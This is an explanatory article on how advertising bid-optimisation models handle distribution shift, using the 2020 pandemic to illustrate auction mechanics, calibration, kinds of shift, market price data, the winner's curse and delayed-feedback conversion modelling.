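# How advertising bid-optimisation models cope with sudden changes such as a pandemic

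## How an automated bidder works and what distribution shift means

Most online advertising is sold through auctions. When somebody opens a web page, a social feed or a page of search results, an auction decides within a fraction of a second which advertisement fills the free space and what the advertiser pays. No human could set bids that quickly. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (Wang, Zhang and Yuan, 2016) mentions one bidding company that claimed to process 32 billion ad impressions a day. The advertiser therefore sets a goal, such as a daily budget or an average price per sale, and software called an automated bidder uses predictions and that goal to set the bid for each auction.

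The predictions come from models that engineers fit to past clicks, sales and prices, which works as long as the present resembles the past. In March 2020, much of commerce stopped resembling the past within weeks. When a bidder's model is wrong, the advertiser quickly loses money by overpaying for some clicks and missing others it should have bought. The easiest way to find where such errors can enter is to follow a single ad opportunity from beginning to end.

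### One ad opportunity, from request to bid

When a person opens a news site, the site sends an ad request to an exchange, which runs the auction. The exchange passes the request to bidding platforms that act for advertisers, and some of these look up further data about the person. Each platform bids or stays out. The exchange picks a winner, the winning ad appears, and a tracker records whether the person clicks and then buys. The ad usually appears less than 100 milliseconds after the page visit. Companies such as Google, Meta, Amazon and LinkedIn run both sides of the trade on their own sites, as Chen (2025) explains in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*, but the steps are similar.

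The bidder receives the request as a list of features, such as the hour, the city, the browser and the address of the page. From these, one model estimates the click-through rate, the chance that the person clicks on the ad. Another estimates the conversion rate, the share of clicks that lead to a conversion, which is the action the advertiser pays to obtain, such as a purchase or a sign-up. Almost all bidding strategies rely heavily on these two estimates, according to *Bid Optimization by Multivariable Control in Display Advertising* (2019).

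Now take an advertiser for whom a conversion is worth $50, and a click for which the predicted conversion rate is 4%. The simplest bid rule is:

bid per click = value of a conversion × predicted conversion rate

That gives $50 × 0.04 = $2.00. A hundred such clicks should bring four purchases worth $200 in total, so the advertiser breaks even at $2.00 a click and gains at any lower price. Google's help page on one of its automated strategies, *Target CPA bidding* (CPA stands for cost per action), describes the same behaviour, with higher bids for more valuable clicks and lower bids for less valuable ones.

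Many exchanges sell impressions (single showings of an ad) and quote the price per thousand, or CPM. Chen's conversion formula multiplies the bid for a conversion by both predicted rates and by 1,000. If 1% of viewers click, the $2.00 bid per click becomes two cents per impression, or a CPM of $20, and the ad competes with others on that figure.

The billing method determines who bears the loss when a prediction is wrong. Chen points out that an advertiser that pays by impression risks overpaying for conversions if either predicted rate is wrong, while one that pays only for completed conversions faces much less risk. In the second case, the platform or the site bears the loss because it has sold an impression for too little. Google offers payment by conversion only in its display campaigns, so most of its advertisers keep at least part of the risk.

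### Second-price and first-price auctions

Whether $2.00 is the right bid depends on the type of auction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Wang, Zhang and Yuan give an example with four advertisers who bid CPMs of $10, $8, $12 and $6. The third advertiser wins and pays a CPM of $10, or one cent for the impression.

Under this rule, an advertiser without a binding budget does best by bidding what the click is worth to it, because its own bid determines only whether it wins, while a competitor's bid sets the price. If the click is worth $2.00, raising the bid to $2.40 adds only auctions where the best competing bid is between $2.00 and $2.40, and the advertiser loses money on each of them. Cutting the bid to $1.50 loses profitable auctions, such as one the advertiser could have won at $1.70 for a gain of 30 cents.

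In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. A bid of $2.00 for a click worth $2.00 earns nothing even when it wins, so the bidder has to bid less than the click is worth, a practice known as bid shading. How much less depends on the competition. If a bid of $1.40 would win half the time, the expected gain is 0.5 × $0.60, or $0.30 per auction. The bidder therefore needs to estimate the bid landscape, the distribution of the highest competing bid, which gives the chance of winning at each bid.

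The data behind that estimate are skewed, because in the second-price exchanges that Wang, Zhang and Yuan describe, a platform sees the market price only when it wins. After a loss, it knows only that the price was higher than its bid. In one public dataset, nine campaigns together won 23.8% of their auctions, which Wang, Zhang and Yuan call a very high rate in practice, so even there more than three quarters of the prices are missing. Google has since begun telling buyers on its exchange, after each auction, the minimum bid that would have won.

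The older literature mostly assumes second-price auctions, but much of the display market has since stopped using them. Google moved its exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, and Twitter followed for mobile apps in 2020, according to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024). Google completed the switch for most of AdSense, its service for website owners, in November 2021. The 2019 change did not affect auctions on Google Search or YouTube, according to Google's *Simplifying programmatic*. Both the click model and the bid landscape therefore mattered to display buyers when the pandemic began, and the landscape estimates for Google's exchange were based on only a short history of first-price auctions.

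### What the advertiser asks for

Most advertisers give the software a goal, not just a value per conversion. The oldest kind of goal is to get as many clicks or conversions as possible from a fixed budget of, say, $1,000 a day. A second is a target cost per conversion, the average price that the advertiser tells the bidder to aim for. The third is a target return on ad spend, a certain amount of sales per dollar of advertising, which accounts for some purchases being larger than others.

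Aggarwal and colleagues write all of these as one problem. Let v be the predicted value of winning an auction and p the payment. The bidder picks which auctions to win so as to make the sum of v as large as possible, subject to one or both of these conditions:

- total p ≤ B, where B is the budget
- total v ≥ τ × total p, where τ is the required return per dollar

For a target cost per conversion, v is the predicted number of conversions and τ is one divided by the target. With a target of $50, the bidder must average at least one predicted conversion for every $50 it spends. At a predicted conversion rate of 4%, a conversion takes 25 clicks on average, so the bidder can again spend an average of $2.00 a click. In practice, the bidder keeps adjusting a multiplier that scales the basic bid up or down to stay within the budget or meet the target average.

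The v in the second condition is a forecast, so a bidder can satisfy the condition by its own calculations and still miss the target in the advertiser's actual results. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* lists a difference between the actual and predicted conversion rates as one reason for a missed target.

### Conversions, retraining and calibration

The auction is over in a tenth of a second, but the outcomes needed to check the model's predictions take longer to arrive. Most clicks come within minutes of the ad's appearance, though some come hours later. A purchase may follow days after the click, and until it does, the record looks the same as that of a click that led to no purchase. This wait is called delayed feedback. As conversions come in, engineers add them to the training data and refit the models, which are then used to set new bids. *A Survey on Bid Optimization in Real-Time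 Bidding Display Advertising* (2023) describes the abundant research on bidding strategies as relying on large volumes of historical ad requests, so bidding strategies, like the click and conversion models, depend on past data.

The bid rule depends on the model being calibrated, meaning that its predicted conversion rates match the rates that occur. Of all the clicks to which the model assigns a 4% chance of conversion, about four in a hundred should convert. Ranking clicks correctly is not enough, because a model that doubled every prediction would still rank them correctly but would bid $4.00 where $2.00 was right. Calibration depends on the period as well as the model, so a model can lose it without any change to its code.

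### Distribution shift and its kinds

Let x stand for the features of a click and y for its outcome, which is 1 for a conversion and 0 for none. P(x) is how often each kind of click occurs, P(y) gives the overall conversion rate, and P(y|x), the probability of y given x, is the conversion rate among clicks of one kind. The 4% in the bid rule is an estimate of P(y|x). Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is applied to, so a change in any of these quantities counts, but the effect on bids depends greatly on which one changes.

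A hypothetical shop sells exercise equipment. Half of its clicks come from computers and convert at 6%, and the other half come from phones and convert at 2%, so the overall conversion rate is 4%.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. For example, if people spend more time at home and computers come to supply 80% of the clicks, the overall conversion rate rises to 5.2%, but the 6% and 2% estimates remain correct, and so do the bids based on them. Any harm comes from kinds of click that were rare in the training data, so that the model had little data to learn from, and from spending plans that assumed the old mix. Bidders face some covariate shift all the time. The training data cover only the impressions that the bidder won, as Wang, Zhang and Yuan note, whereas the model has to predict for every request, and the training sample changes when the bids change.

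In label shift, P(y) changes while the features typical of each outcome, P(x|y), stay the same. Suppose home exercise comes into fashion and the shop's overall conversion rate doubles from 4% to 8%, while the split between computers and phones stays the same among buyers and among non-buyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a conversion then rise by the same factor for every click, so the old predictions are all too low and multiplying their odds by that factor corrects them. The rate on computers goes from 6% to about 11.8%, and the rate on phones from 2% to about 4.1%.

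Concept drift is a change in P(y|x) itself, and it need not follow any common factor. An airline bids on people who search for its name. In ordinary times a good share of them want to book a flight. After a travel ban many want their money back, and they type the same words into the same phones at the same hours. Nothing in x gives the change away. (The boundaries between the terms are loose. Label shift also alters P(y|x), as the shop's numbers show, and some writers reserve "concept drift" for cases in which P(x) holds still.)

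### Gradual, seasonal and abrupt change

Shifts also differ in speed. When tastes drift over a year, regular retraining is mostly enough. Seasonal change is faster, but it repeats. *Real-time Bidding for Online Advertising* (2013), a study of data from a working ad exchange, found periodic patterns in impressions, clicks, bids and conversion rates, and suggested using time-dependent models. If a model's features include the hour and the week, it can use what it learned from last December's data when December returns.

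When change is abrupt, a model has neither time to adjust nor similar past data to learn from. Aggarwal and colleagues note that models of value tend to be fairly stable and that engineers can train them on data from long periods and many advertisers. This helps in ordinary years, but after a sudden change the old data outweigh the new for some time. Much of the theoretical work that the survey covers also assumes that values and prices come from one unchanging distribution. Ad platforms can cause sudden changes too. Google warned advertisers that its update of 17 August 2026 to bidding in budget-limited campaigns might cause temporary fluctuations in performance and traffic.

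A pandemic is especially hard to handle because all three kinds of shift happen at once. Lockdowns change who is online and when, which moves P(x). They also change how ready people are to buy in general, which moves P(y), and what a given search or visit means. The advertiser's reports show only the combined effect. If the exercise shop's overall rate climbs from 4% to 5.2%, the mix of devices may have changed, in which case the bids should stay where they are, or every click may have become more valuable, in which case they should all go up.

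AI safety researchers study this kind of failure because a signal that has long been reliable can suddenly become unreliable. During the COVID-19 crisis, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that machine-learning systems cope badly with such changes and often fail to detect them. Advertising is among the milder settings by CSET's criteria, because new data arrive continuously and no single decision carries high stakes.

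### The parts that can go stale

An automated bidder has several components that depend on past data, and they don't all age at the same speed:

- The conversion model goes stale when P(y|x) moves, and delayed feedback holds up its repair.
- The estimate of the bid landscape goes stale when competitors change their budgets or leave the market. Auction results come back at once, so the evidence for a correction arrives much sooner here.
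- The pacing controller, which adjusts bids through the day or campaign so that the budget lasts as planned, responds to actual spending. Its plan, though, may rest on a forecast of traffic that no longer fits.
- Some bidders replace hand-written rules with a learned policy, a rule for choosing bids that a program derives from logged or simulated auctions by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial, error and reward. *Generative Large-Scale Pre-trained Models for Automated Ad Bidding Optimization* (2025) lists difficulty in adapting to dynamic auctions among the continuing problems of this approach.

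## What happened to advertising auctions and bidders in 2020

Conditions changed for all of these components within a few weeks in the spring of 2020. The market shock is easy to document because the largest platforms belong to listed companies, which had to explain their results to investors at the end of April. It is much harder to establish how the bidders performed.

### The fall in demand and prices

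Facebook (2020) reported on 29 April that demand for advertising had dropped significantly in the last three weeks of March and that its ad prices had also declined. Advertising revenue for the quarter still rose 17% from a year earlier, to $17.4 billion, because the slump came so late. In the first three weeks of April, advertising revenue was about level with the same weeks of 2019. Meanwhile, more people were using the service, with an average of 1.73 billion daily users in March, up 11% from a year earlier. Facebook presumably had more ad space to sell just as buyers withdrew, and both changes push auction prices down.

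Alphabet (2020), Google's parent company, had given a similar account the day before. Its search revenue grew strongly in January and February, began to decline in March and ended that month down by a mid-teens percentage from a year earlier. Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, said that people were searching more, but on less commercial topics, and that advertisers were spending less. Revenue from ads that Google places on other companies' sites ended March down by a low double-digit percentage. On YouTube, brand advertising weakened in mid-March, while direct-response advertising, which aims at an immediate action such as a purchase, grew substantially throughout the quarter.

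Prices in the wider market are less certain. *Covid's Impact on Ad Pricing* (2020), from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, reports a survey of 173 sellers of US advertising, conducted between 29 April and 11 May. It found that 62% had lower CPMs than they had planned for 2020, while 35% saw no real change. Digital ad prices were 16% below plan on average, but that average covers only the 112 sellers who reported a change. If the others are counted as zero, the drop is about 10%. Display ads on the open web had the largest drop, at 34% below plan. Search platforms were down 9%, based on fewer than 20 answers.

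Among sellers whose prices had fallen, 79% of publishers and 86% of programmatic companies, such as exchanges and ad networks, attributed the fall to smaller ad budgets. About half of the publishers also said they had lowered prices to remain competitive. Sales staff make those decisions, so the survey mixes negotiated prices with auction prices. It also compares both with planned prices rather than with prices a year earlier.

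### Eighteen billion bid requests in Spain

In a Spanish study, *How resilient is the Open Web to the COVID-19 pandemic?*, González-Cabañas, Callejo and colleagues (2021) analysed 18.2 billion bid requests that reached the bidding platform of TAPTAP Digital, a mid-sized advertising company, during 2020. To follow the same sellers all year, they kept only the 2,148 websites and apps that appeared every day, which accounted for 83.5% of the requests. They measured price by the bid floor, the lowest bid the seller will accept.

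Spain went into lockdown on 15 March. Bid floors on the open web began to fall about two weeks later, dropped by around 40% between 1 April and 21 May, and did not return to their earlier level until December. Facebook's prices in Spain also fell by 40%, but that fall began on 8 March, a week before the lockdown, and ended on 1 April. They then recovered for most of the year and ended it higher than before the pandemic. People in the industry told the researchers that contracts between advertisers, agencies and bidding platforms may have prevented immediate cancellations on the open web. Facebook advertisers can stop a campaign at any time. A bidder buying in both markets therefore faced one price fall in March and another in April.

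Bid floors are sellers' asking prices, so some of the two-week delay may reflect how slowly sellers lowered them. When González-Cabañas and colleagues compared floors with the prices that TAPTAP paid in auctions it won between June and September, they found a correlation of 0.58, so floors account for about a third of the variation in those prices. They had no open-web data from earlier years and relied on Facebook's price history to rule out a seasonal dip. A university chair named after TAPTAP helped fund the work.

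The study mainly examined whether sites would offer less ad space when it earned less, and found that they did not. The estimated elasticity of supply was −0.06, so a 10% fall in price went with a rise in supply of about 0.6%. This does not prove that volumes held up.

The supply measure was each publisher's fraction of the ad spaces on a given day, averaged over a fixed group of publishers. If this means a fraction of the day's total, as the description suggests, the average would not change if supply fell by the same proportion at every site.

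### Which kinds of shift these were

The move towards less commercial searches is mainly covariate shift, because the mix of queries changed but a search for running shoes may have been worth as much as before. The change in the mix of websites is also mainly covariate shift. Sports sites and apps supplied 9.2% of the Spanish ad spaces before the pandemic and 4.6% during the lockdown, when there was little sport to follow. If the remaining visitors clicked and bought at their old rates, only the expected volume was wrong.

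A similar change happened faster on Amazon. *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models* (Heaven, 2020), an MIT Technology Review article, used data from Nozzle, a London consultancy that advises Amazon sellers on algorithmic advertising. Phone cases, phone chargers and Lego had regularly been among the top ten search terms. At the end of February, products related to COVID-19 took less than a week to fill the top ten in several countries. By the middle of April, shoppers on Amazon's American site were searching mostly for toilet paper, masks, disinfectant and similar goods, which took all ten places.

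Concept drift is harder to see from outside, but two examples illustrate it. Rael Cline, Nozzle's chief executive, told Heaven that the promised delivery time had become one of the best predictors of whether somebody who clicked an ad would buy. Fast delivery used to be a given. Once it became uncertain, two clicks that looked identical to a model without data on delivery times could have very different chances of ending in a sale. Search Engine Land's *4 things we learned about automated bidding during the pandemic*, an opinion piece by a guest author, gives the other example. A bidder may have learned that somebody who searches for a printer from an office building is more likely to buy, and to buy an expensive model, than somebody who searches from home. When offices close, the business buyers search from home too, and a bidder that still relies on the old pattern bids too little for them.

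These figures can't show whether label shift occurred. Identifying it would require conversion rates for many kinds of click, from before and after the pandemic began, but the platforms gave investors figures on revenue, prices and usage.

The price falls were a change in the bid landscape, so they belong to none of the three kinds, which concern clicks and their outcomes. The mix of advertisers also changed. González-Cabañas and colleagues logged 98,700 Facebook ads through a browser add-on installed by volunteers in Spain. Travel companies placed 5.4% of the ads before the pandemic and 1.1% during the lockdown, while the share of games rose from 2% to 15.4%. The volunteers were not a representative sample, but that is unlikely to explain changes this large. When competition weakens in a second-price auction, a bidder pays less even if its bid stays the same. In a first-price auction, it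 keeps paying February's prices unless it notices the change and lowers its bid.

Much of this then reversed. From late June to the end of the year, games were back to 2.7% of ads and travel had recovered to 4.5%. A model refitted in May on lockdown data would have been out of date again by summer.

### Why falling revenue does not show that bidders failed

We can't judge the software by the revenue figures. For example, suppose that a lockdown cuts the true conversion rate from 4% to 1% for the advertiser described earlier, who values a conversion at $50 and bids $2.00 per click.

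A bidder with an up-to-date model lowers its bid to $0.50. It wins fewer auctions and pays less for those it wins, so the platform's revenue drops. A bidder with a stale model keeps bidding $2.00. If it pays close to that, a hundred clicks cost nearly $200 and bring one sale worth $50. The platform's revenue holds up until someone at the company checks the accounts. Where conversion rates rose, as they may have for sellers of gym equipment, a stale bidder would bid too little, and the platform's revenue would be lower than with an up-to-date model.

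Advertisers also cut budgets by hand. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, told investors that search advertising is relatively easy to turn off and then back on, and the sellers in IAB's survey blamed smaller budgets far more often than anything else. An airline that grounds its fleet stops its campaigns whatever its bidder predicts. Such cuts also change the results of everybody who stays in the auction. According to Search Engine Land's guest author, an automated strategy that buys as many clicks as possible worked better than usual in those months. It normally ends up with the cheapest and least promising clicks, but with so many advertisers gone, good clicks were cheap as well, so the strategy did better without predicting anything more accurately.

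For the same reason, the growth of direct-response advertising on YouTube does not prove that bidders adapted well. Automated bidding towards conversions suits that kind of advertising, but it also suits online shops and games companies, many of which had more customers than before.

Judging the bidders themselves would require comparing predicted with actual conversion rates each week, or giving a random share of the traffic to a simpler bidding rule and comparing profits. The public preprints on bidding contain no controlled or peer-reviewed measurement of this kind from 2020. A journal may have published one, and the platforms very probably have the data.

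### What people in the trade reported

The remaining evidence is testimony, nearly all of it from people with something to sell. Cline thought sellers could not leave their bidding algorithms alone. He told Heaven that they were optimising for toilet paper one week, and the next week everybody wanted puzzles or gym equipment. Amazon normally favours sellers who use its warehouses, but Cline said it now seemed to promote those who handled their own deliveries, which took pressure off the warehouses and upset the calculations behind sellers' ad bids. He concluded that companies need a data science team to connect events in the world with what their algorithms do, and Nozzle's business is to advise on this. His examples are still informative because they include specific facts, such as a competitor running out of stock, that a bidder trained on past clicks could not have taken into account.

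The other firms in the article also gave assessments that suited their business. Pactera Edge, a consultancy that companies call in to repair such systems, described automation as being in a tailspin. Featurespace, which sells software for detecting card fraud, said that its models had not suffered much. Its founder, David Excell, had a reason to offer: people were mostly doing less of what they had done before, and they were avoiding the expensive purchases and unfamiliar shops that tend to look like fraud. His engineers had to step in only for a surge in garden equipment and power tools. If he is right, the size of a change in behaviour matters less than whether it takes people into territory that the model has rarely seen. (Articles elsewhere, such as Robitzki, in *The Pandemic Has Seriously Confused Machine Learning Systems*, retold Heaven's reporting, so they add no further witnesses.)

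Smarter Ecommerce, which sells bidding software to online retailers, commented more directly on bidders in *Can PPC bid automation algorithms respond to…* (PPC stands for pay-per-click). It argued that bidding tools had no relevant history to predict from, so they would be reactive at best and ineffective at worst. As evidence it cited its own market data, in which click prices had risen by up to 325% or fallen by up to 95%, depending on the industry. These figures are extremes, and they measure market prices rather than bidders' errors. The company deserves some credit for admitting a weakness in its own kind of product, but it also told retailers that they still needed such software and recommended features that it sells.

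Google was more confident. Peter Oliveira of Google told an online panel of search marketers that Smart Bidding, the company's family of automated strategies, uses both aggregated and recent trends but "favors what's been happening recently". Google earns money from the clicks that Smart Bidding buys, so it has an interest in advertisers leaving it switched on, but there is no particular reason to doubt his description of the design. The statement doesn't specify how strongly the system favours recent data or how many days it needs to adjust, which advertisers would have wanted to know in March. The newest data are also the least complete, because feedback is delayed.

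The guest author at Search Engine Land, who promotes a book and scripts for advertisers in the same piece, took Oliveira's remark as grounds for generally trusting automated bidding in volatile times. One sentence from the supplier is weak support for that conclusion. Practitioners on the panel also reported, in the same piece, that campaigns advertisers had paused needed around two weeks after their return before the bids were good again. The two accounts are compatible, because a system that depends on recent data adapts quickly while the data keep coming but has little information to use when they stop.

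### Measurements from nearby

Some researchers measured how well predictive models performed in 2020, though not for bidders. The closest study to advertising is *Interpretable Deep Learning for Forecasting Online Advertising Costs* (Oldenburg, Han and Kaiser, 2023), which used daily Google search data for 2019 to 2022 from more than 249,000 German advertisers. It used several kinds of model to forecast each advertiser's average price per click 14, 30 and 60 days ahead, and found that including the click prices of similar advertisers helped. At 60 days, the average percentage error of the best model, a neural network, was 19.6% with these prices and 21.4% with the advertiser's own data alone.

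Oldenburg and colleagues report that this advantage persisted through the pandemic. That is a useful hint for modelling the bid landscape, since an advertiser's own records contain little about why its competitors have left. But the result only compares forecasts, and one forecast can beat another while both are badly wrong. A daily average price is also very different from a bid for a single click.

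The best evidence on a model resembling a bidder's conversion model comes from an airline. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (2021) examines models that an international airline used to price extras sold alongside the ticket. One of them predicted the probability that a customer would buy an extra, which is much like predicting a conversion. Its performance dropped from 75% in training to 50% in testing, even though the developers had cross-validated it by repeatedly testing it on data held back from training. Cross-validation offers little protection against changes over time, because the held-back data come from the same period as the rest. The distribution of one of the model's features, the number of days between the booking request and departure, had changed since the pandemic began. That shift is a likely cause of the drop, but a gap between training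 and testing can have other causes, and this is one model at one company.

Banks provide a broader sample. In August 2020, the Bank of England asked them how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning (*How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, 2021). The 26 banks that replied held around 88% of UK bank assets. Just over a third, about nine banks, said their models' performance had suffered. The survey distinguished only between small and large effects, so it did not measure how much accuracy the models lost. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020), a longer article on the same survey, attributes the damage to large movements in economic variables, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which required banks to recalibrate both traditional and machine-learning models.

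Unlike the consultants and vendors, the Bank of England had no bidding or modelling service to sell, though banks may not be entirely frank with their regulator. The Bank's percentage doesn't carry over to advertising, where an advertiser learns within days or weeks whether its clicks have turned into sales. A bank may wait months or years to find out whether a borrower repays, and forbearance lengthened the wait, so some of the banks that reported no harm in August may not have seen it yet.

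## How a wrong conversion forecast becomes a wrong bid

We lack good public figures for what stale forecasts cost bidders in 2020, but we can work through an example using the bid rule. The advertiser in the running example values a conversion at $50, and its model predicts that 4% of clicks will convert, so its bidder offers $2.00 per click. In a second-price auction, the advertiser pays less than its bid, say $1.60 on average. If 4% of clicks do convert, each conversion takes 25 clicks and costs $40, so the advertiser gains an average of 40 cents per click.

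Then a lockdown halves the true conversion rate to 2%. A click is now worth $1.00, so the bidder should offer $1.00, but the model still predicts 4% and the bidder still offers $2.00. If competitors bid as before, the bidder wins the same clicks at the same average price of $1.60. A conversion now takes 50 clicks, so its cost doubles from $40 to $80, and the advertiser loses an average of 60 cents per click.

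### What each error costs

The conversion rate rises for other products. To compare the two cases, suppose that the highest competing bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $1.20 and $2.80. A bid of $2.00 then wins half the auctions at an average price of $1.60, as above. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 auctions, each for one click.

| True conversion rate | Bid | Clicks won | Total cost | Conversions | Cost per conversion | Profit |
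|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $2.00 (correct) | 500 | $800 | 20 | $40 | $200 |
| 2% | $2.00 (stale) | 500 | $800 | 10 | $80 | −$300 |
| 2% | $1.00 (correct) | 0 | $0 | 0 | none | $0 |
| 8% | $2.00 (stale) | 500 | $800 | 40 | $20 | $1,200 |
| 8% | $4.00 (correct) | 1,000 | $2,000 | 80 | $25 | $2,000 |

When the conversion rate doubles, the stale bidder misses 40 sales and $800 of profit. The advertiser is unlikely to notice, because its profit has still risen sixfold and its cost per conversion has halved. On cost per conversion alone, the stale bid even looks better than the correct one. No report shows the missed sales, whereas the $300 loss in the halved case appears in the accounts as soon as the conversions are counted.

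The table holds competitors' bids fixed, but they changed in 2020. Prices fell, which in a second-price auction would have reduced the loss of a bidder still using an outdated forecast.

### Why overbids correct themselves sooner

An advertiser that overbids pays for the data that reveal the mistake. In the example where the conversion rate halves, 500 clicks bring about 10 conversions where the model predicts 20. If the forecast were correct, a shortfall that large would happen only about once in a hundred times, so after spending $800 on those clicks, the advertiser has fairly clear evidence that the forecast is too high.

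An underestimate slows learning when it leaves the bid too low to win many auctions. In the doubled case the bidder still wins 500 clicks, and its model can learn just as much from 40 conversions instead of 20. But if demand rises for a whole category, such as home exercise equipment, competitors with up-to-date models will bid closer to $4.00. The bidder with the outdated model then wins few auctions and gets few new labels (records of whether a click led to a conversion) from which the model could learn that the rate has risen.

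The bidder can get stuck in the same way after a correct adjustment. Once the model has learned that the rate is 2%, the bidder offers $1.00 and, in the market above, wins no auctions. If the rate returns to 4% in the summer, the model has no new clicks from which to learn this, so the bid can stay at $1.00 indefinitely unless somebody intervenes or the model learns from other campaigns.

Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili (2026), in *Auctions Meet Bandits*, describe a working system with this property. They studied auctions for the sponsored place in the search results of a large Asian app store. The store estimates how likely each app is to be installed when shown, multiplies the estimate by the app's bid and gives the place to the app with the highest product. For an app that is new to a search term, the average estimate is:

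estimated install rate = (1 + installs) / (10 + times shown)

Every new app therefore starts with an estimated install rate of 10%. If its true rate is 2%, the estimate drops to about 2.7% after the store has shown the app 100 times and recorded two installs. An app that loses the auction is not shown, so its estimate stays the same even if the estimate is far too low. The store reduces this problem by drawing each app's score at random from a range around its estimate, which lets an app with a low estimate win occasionally.

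Rashid and colleagues also simulated other starting values. A starting rate of 0.2% maximised the total value that the auctions created. This is somewhat above the 0.13% of the median new app, so a slight overestimate gained more value than it lost in wasted impressions. The store's revenue was highest with a starting rate of 10%, about 32% more than with 0.2%. Most of the gain came from new apps with overestimated rates that finished second and pushed up the price for the winner. These are simulations of new apps in one store, but they suggest that a platform may have less reason than its advertisers to remove overestimates.

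### Winning the overestimated clicks

A model that is right on average can still overestimate the conversion rate of the clicks that the bidder wins. Suppose that every click has a 4% chance of converting, but noise makes the model predict 3% for half of them and 5% for the other half. The bidder offers $1.50 for the first half and $2.50 for the rest. Against the same competing bids as before, it wins about 19% of the underestimated clicks and 81% of the overestimated ones.

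The bidder still wins 500 of the 1,000 auctions, and those clicks still bring 20 conversions. But it pays about $878 for them instead of $800, so its profit drops from $200 to $122. The predictions average exactly 4% over all 1,000 auctions but 4.6% over the clicks it wins. If the errors are twice as large, with predictions of 2% and 6%, the bidder wins every overestimated click and none of the others. It then pays an average of $2.00 for clicks worth $2.00 and makes no profit.

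Bidders tend to win the auctions where they have overestimated the chance of a conversion, an effect closely related to what economists call the winner's curse. Noisier predictions make this worse, so a sudden change can cost money even if the prediction errors cancel out on average. The effect also makes a change in the market harder to diagnose, because part of any gap between predicted and actual conversions will be due to selection.

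Standard training does not remove the problem. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that Google uses to predict clicks on search ads. It explains that training typically brings the average error over a whole dataset to zero but often leaves errors on individual examples. These errors matter because an auction compares ads with one another, so each prediction must be right relative to the rest. The paper does not measure how much money selection costs.

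The bidder's selection of clicks also affects what the model learns. If the model misjudges whole groups of clicks, such as those from evening visitors on phones, the bidder buys many clicks from the groups the model overrates and soon has the data to correct those estimates. It buys few from the groups the model underrates, so the errors that remain over time will tend to be underestimates.

### Clicks that have not converted yet

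A conversion can come up to a month after the ad appeared, as Chapelle (2014) pointed out in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*. So far, we have ignored this delay and assumed that the bidder knows at once which clicks converted.

Suppose the advertiser buys 1,000 clicks on a Monday, at the normal conversion rate of 4%. Forty of these people will eventually buy, and every two days half of the remaining buyers do so. There are 20 conversions by Wednesday, 30 by Friday, and about 39 after ten days. If engineers on Wednesday treat every click without a purchase as a failure, they measure a conversion rate of 2%. The clicks cost $1,600, so the cost per conversion appears to be $80. An ordinary Wednesday then looks the same as the collapse described above, and a bidder that reacted to it would halve its bids unnecessarily.

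If engineers wait a month for nearly all the labels to be correct, the model learns only from month-old clicks. Such a model would have spent the first weeks of the pandemic predicting from pre-pandemic conditions. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019) reports that at Twitter even a five-minute delay in updating the model could be very damaging. That model predicted clicks on video ads, which usually happen much sooner than purchases, so the five-minute figure does not apply to online shops. In live tests, methods that corrected for missing labels raised Twitter's revenue per thousand ad requests by 55% compared with training without the correction.

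A shock makes conversions harder to forecast because it can change the delay between click and conversion as well as the conversion rate. Shoppers may put off a purchase until deliveries are reliable again or until they know whether they will keep their jobs. In a Google paper, *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) note that delays differ between advertisers, have a long tail and can change over time.

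Suppose only 10 conversions have arrived by Wednesday, when 20 would be normal. The conversion rate may have halved with the delay unchanged, in which case the right bid is $1.00. Or the rate may still be 4% but people are taking longer, so that only a quarter of the remaining buyers act every two days, in which case the right bid is $2.00. The timing of the 10 conversions hardly helps to distinguish the two cases, because about 5.9 of them should fall on the first day if the rate has halved and about 5.4 if the delay has grown. The totals separate slowly. After six days, about 18 conversions should have arrived if the rate has halved and 23 if the delay has grown, and after ten days about 19 and 31.

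### Chapelle's delay model

Chapelle's solution was to estimate the conversion rate and the delay together. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the mathematics. For a click with features x, let p(x) be the probability that it ever converts. If it does, the delay follows an exponential distribution with rate λ(x), so the average delay is 1/λ(x). The probability of what the engineers have seen so far, known as the likelihood, takes one of two forms:

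- for a click that converted after a delay d: p(x) × λ(x) × e^(−λ(x)d)
- for a click of age a that has not converted: 1 − p(x) + p(x) × e^(−λ(x)a)

The expression for an unconverted click adds the probabilities of two possibilities. The person will never buy, with probability 1 − p(x), or will buy but has not done so by click age a, with probability p(x) × e^(−λ(x)a). Training searches for the p and λ that maximise the sum of the logarithms of every click's expression. Ktena and colleagues explain that engineers then keep only p for setting bids.

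In the example, a new click has a 4% chance of converting. If it hasn't converted after two days, the chance that it still will is about 2%, and after ten days it is about 0.1%. The longer a click goes without a conversion, the more the model counts it as a failure. On an ordinary Wednesday, the model accounts for only half of the conversions being due and correctly estimates a 4% rate from 20 conversions.

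Safari and colleagues list several assumptions behind the likelihood, including that the true conversion rate stays fixed over time. They also found the fitting slow and proposed a shortcut, which fits a simple model that counts all unconverted clicks as failures, then corrects the result for the share of conversions that should have arrived by each click's age. On the ordinary Wednesday, the correction divides 2% by one half to give 4%. When only 10 conversions have arrived, it turns 1% into 2%. The 2% estimate is right if the true rate has halved, but if the delay has grown, only a quarter of the conversions have arrived and the true rate is still 4%.

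Real delays also do not fit the exponential curve very well. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, note that delays are often periodic and replace the exponential curve with a flexible one learned from the data. Their model predicted conversion rates better than the exponential version on a real dataset. But a more flexible curve still describes past delays, so it offers no special protection when the delays change.

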